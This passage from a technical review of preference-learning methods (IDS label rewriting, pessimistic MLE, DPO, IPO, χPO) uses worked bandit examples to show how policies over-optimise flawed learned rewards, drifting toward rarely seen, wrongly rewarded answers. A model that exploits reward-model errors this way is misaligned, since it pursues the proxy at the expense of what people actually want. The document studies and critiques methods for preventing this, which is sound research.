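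Pessimism also needs the best arm to be well covered. If arm 3 had a true reward of 2 instead of 0, it would probably win its one comparison, but with c = 2 and the same bound on the rewards, pessimism would still choose arm 1 and lose one unit of reward. A thousand more comparisons of arms 1 and 2 would not help. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a related danger in methods that train a policy on preferences. In their three-armed example, the starting policy is already the best available, but its best arm is poorly covered and can lose by chance. Training then makes the policy worse by more than 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.098. They point out that traditional pessimism does not rule this out, since it is guaranteed only to compete with the best policy that the data cover.

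Zhu and colleagues look for another method because the confidence set is hard to compute for a neural network and the network's outputs may have no useful bound.

### Letting the reward model rewrite its labels

IDS starts from ordinary reward training. Each comparison i pairs an arm a with an arm a′, and its label y_i is 1 if a won and 0 if a′ won. In every epoch, the algorithm first updates the reward model's parameters θ by gradient descent on the current labels:

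θ ← θ − α·∇L(θ; y).

Then it moves each label part of the way towards the model's new prediction:

y_i ← (1 − β)·y_i + β·σ(r̂(a) − r̂(a′)).

The label step β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 is equivalent to ordinary training. A label of 0.8 enters the loss as if *a* had won 80% of that comparison and lost the other 20%.

Calculating a few epochs by hand shows the intended effect. We treat the common pair (arms 1 and 2) and the rare pair (arms 1 and 3) separately, and choose α so that each epoch changes the common pair's gap by 4 times the difference between the pair's average label and the model's prediction. The rare pair has a thousandth as many comparisons, so its multiplier is 0.004. We set β to 0.1.

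In the first epoch, the model predicts 0.5 for both pairs. The common gap moves by 4·(0.731 − 0.5) = 0.924, which raises the prediction to 0.716. The 731 labels that began at 1 fall to 0.972 and the 269 that began at 0 rise to 0.072, so their average hardly changes. The rare gap moves by 0.004·(1 − 0.5) = 0.002, and its label drops to 0.95.

| Epoch | Common gap r̂(1) − r̂(2) | Average common label | Rare gap r̂(3) − r̂(1) | Rare label |
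|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.729 | 0.0020 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 0.729 | 0.0038 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.729 | 0.0054 | 0.865 |
| Limit | 0.99 | 0.729 | 0.020 | 0.505 |

The model finishes learning the common pair before that pair's labels have moved much, but the rare pair's label softens to 50/50 while its reward has barely changed. With hard labels, the rare pair's reward gap would reach 2 after about 2,100 epochs and keep growing.

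Zhu and colleagues describe this in terms of two time scales. The rewards of a pair change at a rate proportional to α times the pair's share of the data, and the labels change at rate β. If the labels change much more slowly than the rewards for common pairs and much faster for rare pairs, the model learns the common pairs and ignores the rare ones.

Their Theorem 3.3 makes the first half of this precise, for a single pair in continuous time. Let N be the pair's number of comparisons, μ the fraction that its first arm won and T the training time, and suppose that βT is at most a small ε while αNT is large. The model's predicted win rate at time T is then within

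max(2(1 − e^(−ε)), e^(−μ(1−μ)αNT))

of μ. With μ = 0.73 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.02 once αNT reaches 20. (The printed proof bounds the square of the error, which would be a weaker result, but following the error itself through the same equations gives the stated bound.) The second half, about rare pairs, is an informal argument.

Ordinary label smoothing replaces every label of 1 with a fixed number such as 0.9, and every 0 with 0.1, so it does not create such a race. According to *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a paper on the Bradley–Terry loss, this weakens the training signal uniformly across pairs. On the three-arm data, a label of 0.9 keeps arm 3's estimated reward finite but leaves it 2.2 above arm 1's. It also shrinks the gap between arms 1 and 2 from its correct value of 1 to 0.78.

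### Where IDS ends up if nobody stops it

Theorem 3.3 covers training that stops before the common labels have moved far. Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix (Theorem B.1) that, with unlimited data, the only stationary point of IDS gives every arm the same reward. If training kept going, the algorithm would therefore lose all the differences in reward it had learned.

The proof, however, uses a different rule from the one printed in the paper. It uses one number y for all comparisons of a pair, labelling the first arm's wins y and its losses 1 − y. As y approaches the model's prediction p, the label for losses approaches 1 − p. Suppose the model has correctly learned p = 0.731. The average label then drifts to 0.731² + 0.269² = 0.61, the reward gap shrinks to match, and this repeats until p is 1/2. Under the printed rule, the labels for wins and losses both approach p, their average can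 stay the same, and any set of rewards is stationary once the labels agree with it.

For a table of rewards, one can work out where the printed rule ends. In each epoch, the reward of arm a changes by α/n times the sum, over its comparisons, of label minus prediction. Each label meanwhile changes by β times prediction minus label. If the steps are small, the total change in the rewards is therefore α/(nβ) times the total amount by which the labels have fallen. At the end the labels equal the predictions, so

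r̂(a) = (α/(nβ))·Σ(original label − final prediction),

summed over the comparisons of a, with labels and predictions counted from a's side. This is exactly the condition for minimising the original summed loss plus (γ/2)·Σ r̂(a)², with γ = nβ/α. IDS with a table is thus a roundabout way of applying the ordinary penalty on large rewards.

The earlier results for that penalty also apply here. Arm 1 ranks first again once nβ/α exceeds about 1.5, and the right penalty strength still depends on the unknown spread of the true rewards. If α and β stay fixed, even unlimited data does not remove the distortion. For example, when β/α is 0.1 and labellers compare two arms with a true gap of 1, the learned gap converges to 0.80 as the number of comparisons grows.

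| Method on the unlucky dataset | r̂(1) − r̂(2) | r̂(3) − r̂(1) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | −1 | Arm 1 |
| MLE | 1.00 | ∞ | Arm 3 |
| One gradient step, α = 2.17 | 1.00 | −0.50 | Arm 1 |
| Pessimism, rewards bounded, c = 2 | 1.06 | −0.2 | Arm 1 |
| Labels fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.78 | 2.20 | Arm 3 |
| IDS, nβ/α = 2, small steps | 0.99 | −0.10 | Arm 1 |

None of the methods recovers the true reward of arm 3, and none could from a single misleading comparison. The methods that work rank arm 3 below arm 1.

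Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant meant to fix the defect identified in Theorem B.1. It leaves the labels unchanged and weights each comparison by max(2c_i − 1, 0), where the confidence c_i starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction. The true rewards are a stationary point of this variant, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the original. They take this result, together with the failure of the MLE, as a hint that a method's behaviour with unlimited data may be a poor guide to its behaviour with few samples per parameter. That seems right, since a method can have the correct limit and still be useless at the sample sizes developers have.

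### The simulation

The paper's bandit experiment extends the hard example to 10 and 20 arms, with 60 comparisons in total. It uses a learning rate of 0.01, a label step of 0.001 and a uniform reference policy. Zhu and colleagues compared the MLE, pessimistic MLE and IDS. For the first two, test loss rose during training, and the policies' true reward fell under strong optimisation. With IDS, test loss fell until it converged, and the policy reached the best possible true reward.

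The paper shows one run with one random seed to keep the plot clean, because the curves depend heavily on which comparisons happen to come out wrong. That dependence is a good reason to run many seeds, since a single dataset can't show how often IDS rescues the policy. The paper also averages the test loss over all pairs of arms. If every pair counts equally, rare arms weigh far more in the test than in the data, which would make overfitting easier to see than on an ordinary held-out set.

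The failure of pessimism here is less informative than it looks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it failed because the rewards were unbounded, which is part of the reason. But their formula also differs from the 2023 method. It subtracts √([(L + εI)⁻¹]ₐₐ/n) from each arm, where L is a matrix of comparison frequencies and ε a small constant, with no reference arm and no multiplier c. On the three-arm data, arm 3's penalty exceeds arm 1's by at most about 0.14, whatever the value of ε. That difference is too small to offset arm 3's learned lead of 2, whether or not the rewards are bounded.

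The strength of IDS at these settings depends on the number of gradient steps between label updates. With one step per epoch, as in the printed algorithm, the effective penalty nβ/α is 6, above the three-arm threshold of 1.5. If the rewards instead update after each of the 60 comparisons, the effective penalty is 0.1, and arm 3 would eventually rank first in the three-arm bandit.

### The language-model test

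The second experiment replaces the table with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues took prompts and answers from HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and discarded the human labels. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset as the true reward, and drew new labels from it using the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to these labels, then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against each.

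Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under IDS kept falling until it levelled off. The paper's best evidence for IDS comes from the policy stage, which used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss from each method. Early stopping had therefore dealt with the visible overfitting in the baseline, but the baseline policy still overoptimised within a few thousand steps, whereas the true reward kept growing with IDS.

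They repeated the test on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The baseline's test accuracy dropped less there than on HH, and the two methods' reward models had similar loss and accuracy. The resulting policies still differed significantly in true reward, as one would expect if the important errors are on answers that rarely appear in the test set.

It is doubtful that the two-time-scale theory explains these results. No pair in such a dataset has a thousand comparisons. An answer is well covered only in the sense that the network has seen many similar ones, and the theory does not model similarity. The label step was also 0.7, too large for the slow label updates that Theorem 3.3 requires. Only 30% of the original label remains after the first update, 9% after the second and 3% after the third. If the model gives the winning answer a probability of 0.6 after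 one epoch, that answer's label drops from 1 to 0.72. From the third epoch on, the model is learning almost entirely from its own earlier predictions. IDS may therefore work largely as a gentle form of early stopping, letting the network settle on what it learned in its first epoch or two.

The implementation also restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, because bad labels in one epoch could damage the model. The reported losses come from a separate test set, so selecting checkpoints this way does not inflate the results, but some of the stability may come from the checkpoints rather than the softened labels.

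The policy stage also used an unusually weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001 (λ = 1,000), compared with the 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. Such a weak penalty makes overoptimization more likely, so the advantage of IDS might be smaller at ordinary settings.

### What later work adds

A search of arXiv that included papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent tests of IDS. The closest related work is by Rashidinejad and Tian, who also update preference labels during training. Their method moves labels towards values at which untrustworthy comparisons stop producing gradients. Combined with a new training objective, it beat DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model) by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. These results make the general idea more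 plausible, but they don't test IDS, because the method uses a different label rule and no separate reward model.

Soft labels are also used without the model rewriting them during training. Cohere trained the reward model described in *Command A* on labels derived partly from the strength of human preferences and partly from several reward models, with 0.5 for ties. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on reward models that generalise across tasks, reports that ordinary label smoothing was critical in training its models, despite discouraging past experience with language models.

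*Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts* is a theoretical study of a sequence of models, each trained on the previous one's predictions for fresh examples. The early rounds remove noise, but every round also loses some of the true signal, so the error falls and then rises. IDS differs in keeping the same examples and the same model, but the trade-off is similar. A developer using IDS still has to choose a label step and decide when to stop.

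All these experiments on IDS, like the three-arm example, use unbiased labels, so they do not test the other cause that Zhu and colleagues allow for, bias in human preferences. Suppose the long, confident biography impresses labellers, and they prefer it to the correct answer in 700 of a thousand comparisons. The learned reward then puts it 0.85 above the correct answer. One gradient step also ranks the biography first, pessimism with c = 2 subtracts only 0.06 from its reward, and IDS treats the pair as common and so learns the labellers' mistake.

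## Training directly on preferences with two to four options

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, in 2023. In a bandit, a single unlucky comparison does just as much harm under DPO as it does with a learned reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO has the same optimum as reward training followed by reinforcement learning, so DPO produces a probability of 0 or 1 where the learned reward would be infinite. They propose a variant with a bounded target, identity preference optimization (IPO), and compare the two methods on very small bandits.

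### The reward inside the policy

The derivation starts from the solution given earlier, π(a) = π0(a)·exp(λ·r̂(a))/Z. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work with the weight on the KL penalty, τ = 1/λ, so a large τ means a strong pull towards the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives

r̂(a) = τ·ln(π(a)/π0(a)) + τ·ln Z.

For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But it is the same for all arms, so it cancels from reward gaps. Write h(i, j) for the change in the log-odds of arm i against arm j since the reference policy:

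h(i, j) = ln(π(i)/π(j)) − ln(π0(i)/π0(j)).

The reward gap r̂(i) − r̂(j) is then τ·h(i, j). Putting this into the cross-entropy loss gives the DPO loss for a comparison that arm w won and arm l lost:

−ln σ(τ·h(w, l)).

Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers 50% each and the trained policy gives them 73% and 27%. Then h is 1, and at τ = 1 the loss on a comparison that Ramaphosa wins is 0.31, the same as for a reward model with a gap of 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls τ·ln(π(a)/π0(a)) the policy's implicit reward.

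Proposition 1 of the IPO paper states that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy. Proposition 4 drops the condition on preferences and requires only that the reward loss have a finite minimum. The proof matches policies to reward tables. Every table has an optimal policy, and every policy that gives all arms some probability is optimal for the table of its own implicit rewards. The policy's DPO loss equals that table's cross-entropy loss. A policy with a lower DPO loss than the two-stage policy would therefore have a table that fits the comparisons better than the maximum likelihood estimate, which is impossible.

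The finite-minimum condition excludes the unlucky dataset, where the loss on arm 3's single win keeps falling as τ·h(3, 1) grows. On that dataset, DPO moves all the probability to arm 3 whatever the value of τ.

### When one arm always wins

The smallest example has two arms, a uniform reference policy and labellers who always prefer arm 1. The best-fitting reward gap is again infinite, so DPO's optimal policy is (1, 0) for every τ, however large.

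IPO is a special case of a more general method, which maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL divergence. Here Ψ is a function and p is the probability that arm i, drawn from the policy, beats arm j, drawn from the source of the data. If Ψ is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ψ(p) equals r*(i) − r*(j). Averaging over j leaves r*(i) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so an arm's reward is its average win rate, which lies between 0 and 1.

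With two arms drawn equally often, each arm is compared with itself half the time, which counts as half a win. Arm 1 has an average win rate of 3/4 and arm 2 has 1/4. The gap is 0.5, so IPO gives arm 1 a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which again depends on the penalty strength τ: it is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

The same calculation for less certain preferences shows how the methods differ elsewhere.

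| Arm 1 wins | Reward gap, DPO | Reward gap, IPO | π(1) at τ = 1, DPO | π(1) at τ = 1, IPO | π(1) at τ = 0.1, DPO | π(1) at τ = 0.1, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.56 | over 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.62 | over 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.99 |

Under DPO, going from a 99% to a 99.6% win rate adds as much reward as going from 50% to 73%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reasonably object to this. But the table shows that comparing the methods at equal τ is not quite fair. When preferences are nearly even, the log-odds are about four times p − 1/2, so IPO at a given τ behaves roughly like DPO at 4τ. IPO is more conservative partly because of this difference in scale, and only the bottom row shows a qualitative difference between the methods.

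Small samples of human preferences often look unanimous, though real preferences seldom are. If people prefer one of two answers 80% of the time, all three judges in a sample of three will agree in 52% of cases.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that the penalty can slow DPO's approach to its extreme policy but can't change where it ends up. Giving arm 1 a probability of 99% takes h = 4.6, which is an implicit reward gap of 0.46 at τ = 0.1 and of 46 at τ = 10. At a gap of 46, the loss and its slope are both about 10⁻²⁰, so plain gradient descent would never reach 99%. A strong penalty can therefore restrain a real DPO run even though it has no effect on the optimum.

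### IPO's target for a single comparison

Developers see individual results, not win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that they can minimise

(h(w, l) − 1/(2τ))²

over the observed comparisons. The half arises because each comparison counts twice, once from each side. From the winner's side the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/τ, and from the loser's side both are 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives a parabola centred halfway between.

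One comparison thus sets a target shift of 1/(2τ) in the policy's log-odds, and the loss penalises any further shift, whereas DPO always rewards a further shift, if only slightly. When labellers compare a pair many times and the first arm wins a fraction p of the time, the targets of 1/(2τ) and −1/(2τ) average to (p − 1/2)/τ, as in the table above.

On the unlucky dataset, the thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2 give h(1, 2) = 0.23/τ, and the single win for arm 3 gives h(3, 1) = 0.5/τ. IPO therefore still shifts the policy towards the biography, and by more than twice as much as from the Zuma answer towards the correct one. With the reference policy used earlier, (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), lowering τ to 0.3 raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.60, but at τ = 0.1 it drops to 0.14 and the biography has 0.85. In this bandit, IPO only delays over-optimisation until τ is smaller, although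 *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which uses IPO, credits its bounded preferences with resolving the over-optimisation seen in DPO. IPO is still an improvement on DPO, which moves all the probability to the biography at any τ, but the developer has to know how far τ can be lowered.

A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which exaggerates near-ties and understates clear preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the margin can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. If the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 30% and the other 70%, a perfect IPO fit at τ = 1 raises the preferred answer to only 41%. One could reply that a penalty this strong is meant to keep the policy close to the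 reference.

### Three arms, each pair compared once

In their first experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take three arms, A, B and C, and compare each pair once. Of the eight possible sets of results, six rank the arms and two form a cycle. The experiment uses a ranking in which A beats B and C, and B beats C. They train a policy with one free parameter per arm for 18,000 steps, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and random batches of nine comparisons.

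DPO converged to always choosing A at every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. IPO's target is a gap in log-probability, relative to the reference policy, of 1/(2τ) between B and C, between A and B, and between A and C. These three gaps cannot all hold at once, and the least-squares solution is a gap of 1/(3τ) between each neighbouring pair. With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 at τ = 10, then 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

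They repeated the run with ten random seeds and found very narrow confidence intervals. All ten runs used the same three results, though, so the intervals measure variation from the optimiser but not from the labels. Different labels can change the outcome considerably. If the three results form a cycle, every arm has one win and one loss, and both methods return the reference policy. If the labellers had no preference and answered at random, DPO would still put all the probability on one arm in three datasets out of four.

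Fisch and colleagues used nearly the same example to show that IPO can weaken a preference when given more evidence for it. With only two results, A over B and B over C, IPO can fit both exactly, and it shifts the log-odds of A against C by 1/τ. Adding a third result, A over C, shrinks that shift to 2/(3τ), even though the new result agrees with the other two. At τ = 1, the odds of A against C drop from 2.7 to 1.9. This happens because the squared loss penalizes the existing lead of A over C as too large.

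### A dataset that does not match its description

In the second experiment, one arm never wins, so DPO should drive its probability to zero at every τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive than a policy that always picks one arm, but much more common, because with many possible answers and few comparisons, some answers will never win. They report that DPO again ignored the reference policy, while IPO lowered the arm's probability gradually as τ changed.

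The printed dataset cannot have produced this result. It contains two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. Arms A and B each have a win, and C does not appear at all. The DPO loss is

−ln σ(τ·h(A, B)) − ln σ(−τ·h(A, B)),

which is smallest at h(A, B) = 0. The IPO loss is smallest there too. With a uniform reference policy, any policy that gives A and B equal weight is therefore optimal for both methods, whether C gets nothing or nearly everything. Training would not push C either way, because h(A, B) does not depend on C's parameter and no batch ever changes it. Both methods would leave C about where it started.

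The preprint (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) has the same mismatch, since it prints the same two comparisons with the same description. An appendix in both versions illustrates the underlying point for IPO with an example in which the data never include the third of three arms, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. The theorem that IPO has a unique solution therefore assumes that the data cover every arm the reference policy can choose.

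The printed data are most likely missing a comparison in which B beats C. The text describes the pair A and C as "completely unobserved", which makes sense only if the data include the other two pairs. With that comparison added, C has one loss and no wins. DPO's optimum becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0) for every τ, while IPO gives C a probability of 0.32 at τ = 10, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. This matches the reported behaviour, so the conclusion probably holds and only the printed data are wrong.

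### Four arms and then a thousand

The published version adds a test with four arms whose preferences no reward table can represent exactly, because arm 1 usually beats arm 2, arm 2 usually beats arm 3 and arm 3 usually beats arm 1. Each entry below is the probability that the row's arm beats the column's arm, except in the last two columns, which show the arm's IPO reward and best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, both calculated for pairs drawn uniformly.

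| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Arm 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −0.54 |
| Arm 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.28 |
| Arm 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose arm 4, which beats every other arm 75% of the time, while DPO chose arm 1. They attribute DPO's choice to arm 1's 99% win rate against arm 2.

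That explanation does not hold up if labellers see all pairs equally often. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the fitted rewards must reproduce each arm's average win rate:

average over j of σ(r̂(i) − r̂(j)) = average over j of p(i beats j).

The left side increases with r̂(i) and is the same function for every arm, so an arm with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward. DPO's rewards therefore rank the arms in the same order as IPO's, whatever the preferences are. This holds for any distribution over arms, provided the two arms in each pair are drawn independently from it. At τ = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy gives arm 4 a probability above 99.9%, and IPO's gives it 78%. The reported disagreement must have come from something else, perhaps an uneven sample of pairs, but the paper does not say how the pairs were sampled. DPO is overconfident in this example, but the log-odds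 do not in general make it choose a different arm from IPO.

An appendix extends the problem to 1,000 arms, with 1,000 random comparisons. The labellers are indifferent between all the arms, so the correct policy is the uniform reference policy. Each arm appears in two comparisons on average, so about 23% of the arms only ever win and another 23% only ever lose. At low τ, both methods ended up far from the uniform policy. Raising τ moved IPO closer to it but hardly affected DPO, which gave some losing arms probabilities around e⁻⁵⁷.

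In a further test with 100 arms and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy with more data, and IPO needed far fewer comparisons at every τ. These tests favour IPO by design, because the correct policy is the starting one, so a method that learned nothing would score perfectly. The factor of four in the units also favours IPO. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so at equal τ DPO would need about sixteen times as much data to get equally close to uniform, even if no reward diverged.

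### Why ordinary RLHF suffers less

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF fails less badly than DPO in practice, even if the two have the same optimum, because the reward model underfits. A regularised reward model never reaches the infinite rewards that one-sided results would require, and its moderate rewards keep the policy near the reference. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same group, gives the same explanation.

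This answer fits the three-arm bandit, where a strong enough penalty on large rewards put arm 1 back in first place, which no choice of τ can do for DPO. But neither paper's bandit analysis includes training a reward model, so the answer is a plausible conjecture for both.

Fisch and colleagues test a similar method, which they call distillation. They first train an explicit reward model, then fit the policy by minimising the squared error between τ·h(i, j) and the model's reward gap. If the pairs cover all possible answers, the result is the optimal RLHF policy for that reward model, with no reinforcement learning. If the rewards are finite, the policy also gives no answer a probability of zero. In a bandit, distilling the unregularised MLE would change nothing, so any benefit must come from how the reward model generalises or how it is regularised.

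The main experiment uses summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward model as the true reward. The 30,000 training comparisons were selected to vary how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time, although the true reward tends to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every policy distilled from reward models beat both DPO and IPO. In those cases, distilling from five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases generally worked best. This requires knowing which bias to expect, and developers often don't. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an added bias, the same approach beat the starting policy in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO. An explicit reward model seems to help mainly when the training comparisons are misleading.

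*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that in datasets with one label per pair, DPO's exact optimum ignores the reference policy completely. Real DPO runs still stay near the reference policy because developers stop early or use weight decay, which penalises large parameters. But DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes unconstrained training. When Hu and colleagues trained both methods on a three-arm bandit with the same extra penalty on the policy, the two solutions moved further apart as the penalty grew. So the two methods are equivalent in unconstrained training, where both can break down, but may differ under the constraints that make them usable.

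*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy. When the policy model can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The paper also finds a gap when both models are adequate but data are finite. If only k of the reward's d parameters matter, a reward model built to exploit this has an error of order k·ln(d)/n with n samples, compared with d/n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, that is roughly 69/n compared with 1,000/n, ignoring constants. This is a precise example of how restricting the reward model can help, provided the restriction suits the problem.

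*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that if a fraction γ of the labels are coin flips, DPO's loss of reward is of order γ, while RLHF with a large enough reward model reduces it to order γ². It adds that this does not make RLHF better in every case. This advantage for RLHF is hard to reconcile with Proposition 4, since a reward table already has all the capacity it could need. With a true reward gap of 1 and γ = 0.08, the better arm wins 71.3% of the labelled comparisons instead of 73.1%. A reward table and DPO both learn a gap of 0.91 from those labels.

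## An example in which the KL penalty fails because options are missing from the data

In the three-arm bandit, a single unlucky comparison ruined the learned reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct an example in which labellers never see the arms that matter. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the failure does not depend on infinite estimates. They use the example to argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and propose a method called χPO, which changes one function in the DPO loss.

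### Two rewards that the data cannot tell apart

The example has four arms. In the table, n is the number of comparisons, and the descriptions relate each arm to the question about the South African president.

| Arm | Possible answer | Reference probability | Reward r₁ | Reward r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | Names Ramaphosa and stops | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a1 | Long, accurate answer | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
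| a2 | Long biography of the wrong person | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | Names Zuma | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The true reward is r₁. The developer's reward model can represent only r₁ and r₂, which assign the same rewards to the common arms but differ in which of the two rare arms has an excellent reward.

Each comparison draws two arms from the reference policy, so n comparisons include neither a1 nor a2 with probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n). This is 0.135 for n = 1,000 and never less than 1/16. (The printed proof counts one arm per comparison instead of two, but its bound of 0.06 still holds.) When both arms are missing, r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well, and Huang and colleagues assume that the tie is broken in favor of r₂.

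The example works without that assumption. For large n, another 27% of datasets contain exactly one comparison with a rare arm, and about 38% of those comparisons favour r₂. The wrong reward therefore wins outright in at least 10% of datasets.

### What DPO learns at each penalty strength

Huang and colleagues write β for the weight on the KL penalty, so β = 1/λ. With r₂ as the learned reward, DPO's policy is proportional to π0(a)·exp(r₂(a)/β). These are the policy's values for n = 1,000.

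| β | π(a0) | π(a2) | π(a3) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.486 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.001 | 0.377 | 0.311 |
| 0.145 | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.470 |
| 0.072 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.957 | under 0.001 | 0.022 |

The reference policy earns 0.25, and a policy that always chose a0 would earn 0.5. At β = 10, the penalty is so strong that DPO hardly improves on the reference. At β = 0.05, DPO multiplies the weight of a0 by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the weight of a2 by e²⁰, about 485 million. This makes a2 about 22 times as likely as a0, although it started out a thousand times rarer. The two arms have equal weight at β = 1/(2 ln n), which is 0.072 here.

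At β = 0.05, both arms that appear in the data have lost probability to an arm that no labeller saw. Researchers have noticed something similar in real DPO runs, where the preferred and rejected answers can both become less likely during training.

DPO does well in the row for β = 0.145, which complicates the argument. This value, 1/ln n, makes the weight of a0 about √n times that of either a2 or a3, so the loss compared with always choosing a0 is only about 1/√n. With a single prompt, a developer who knew the right β could therefore avoid both problems.

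Huang and colleagues close this gap in an appendix by adding a second prompt, which comes up half the time. On this prompt, a0 has a small reward ζ = ln 2/(2 ln n), the other arms have zero reward, and r₁ and r₂ agree. The reference policy again chooses a0 with probability 1/2, so DPO chooses it with probability e^(ζ/β)/(e^(ζ/β) + 1), which is at most 2/3 if β is at least 1/(2 ln n). The penalty that protects the policy on the original prompt is therefore too strong for the policy to learn such a small difference in reward on the new prompt.

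With both prompts, no β works well. If β is at most 1/(2 ln n), DPO loses at least 1/16 whenever the tie goes to r₂. If β is larger, DPO loses at least ln 2/(16 ln n), which falls slowly as n grows. The same calculation gives a slightly tighter bound of ln 2/(12 ln n), so n would have to exceed 10²⁵ before the loss could drop below 0.001. In contrast, χPO's loss is of order 1/√n.

These rates describe the hardest problem for each n. That problem changes as n grows, because both ζ and the probability of the rare arms shrink, so the rates do not describe one developer collecting more data on a fixed problem. If ζ stayed fixed and β were 1/ln n, the loss on the added prompt would shrink roughly as n^(−ζ), which is slow for small ζ but eventually much faster than 1/ln n.

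### What the chi-squared divergence charges for a rare arm

The chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference. Huang and colleagues define it with a factor of 1/2:

χ²(π‖π0) = ½·Σ π0(a)·(π(a)/π0(a) − 1)², summed over arms.

Suppose a policy raises one arm to a probability of 0.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion.

| Change in the arm's probability | KL | Chi-squared |
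|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 2.76 | 125 |
| 0.0001 to 0.5 | 3.91 | 1,250 |

The two penalties are similar for a common arm. For an arm that starts with probability 0.001, the chi-squared penalty is 45 times as large as the KL penalty. Making the arm ten times rarer adds only 1.15 to the KL penalty but multiplies the chi-squared penalty by ten.

The chi-squared charge grows at the right speed because it tracks how unreliable the learned reward is. Let e(a) be the error in r̂(a) once the zero point is fixed, and let ε² be the average of e(a)² under the reference policy, which ordinary reward training keeps small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any other policy satisfies

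Σ π(a)·|e(a)| ≤ ε·√C(π), where C(π) = Σ π(a)²/π0(a) = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π0).

A policy that always picks an arm of reference probability p has C = 1/p, so its estimated reward could be wrong by as much as ε/√p. With ε of order 1/√n, this is about one over the square root of the number of times the arm appears in the data, which is the same quantity that pessimistic MLE subtracts. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is only ln(1/p), which grows more slowly than 1/√p as p approaches 0.

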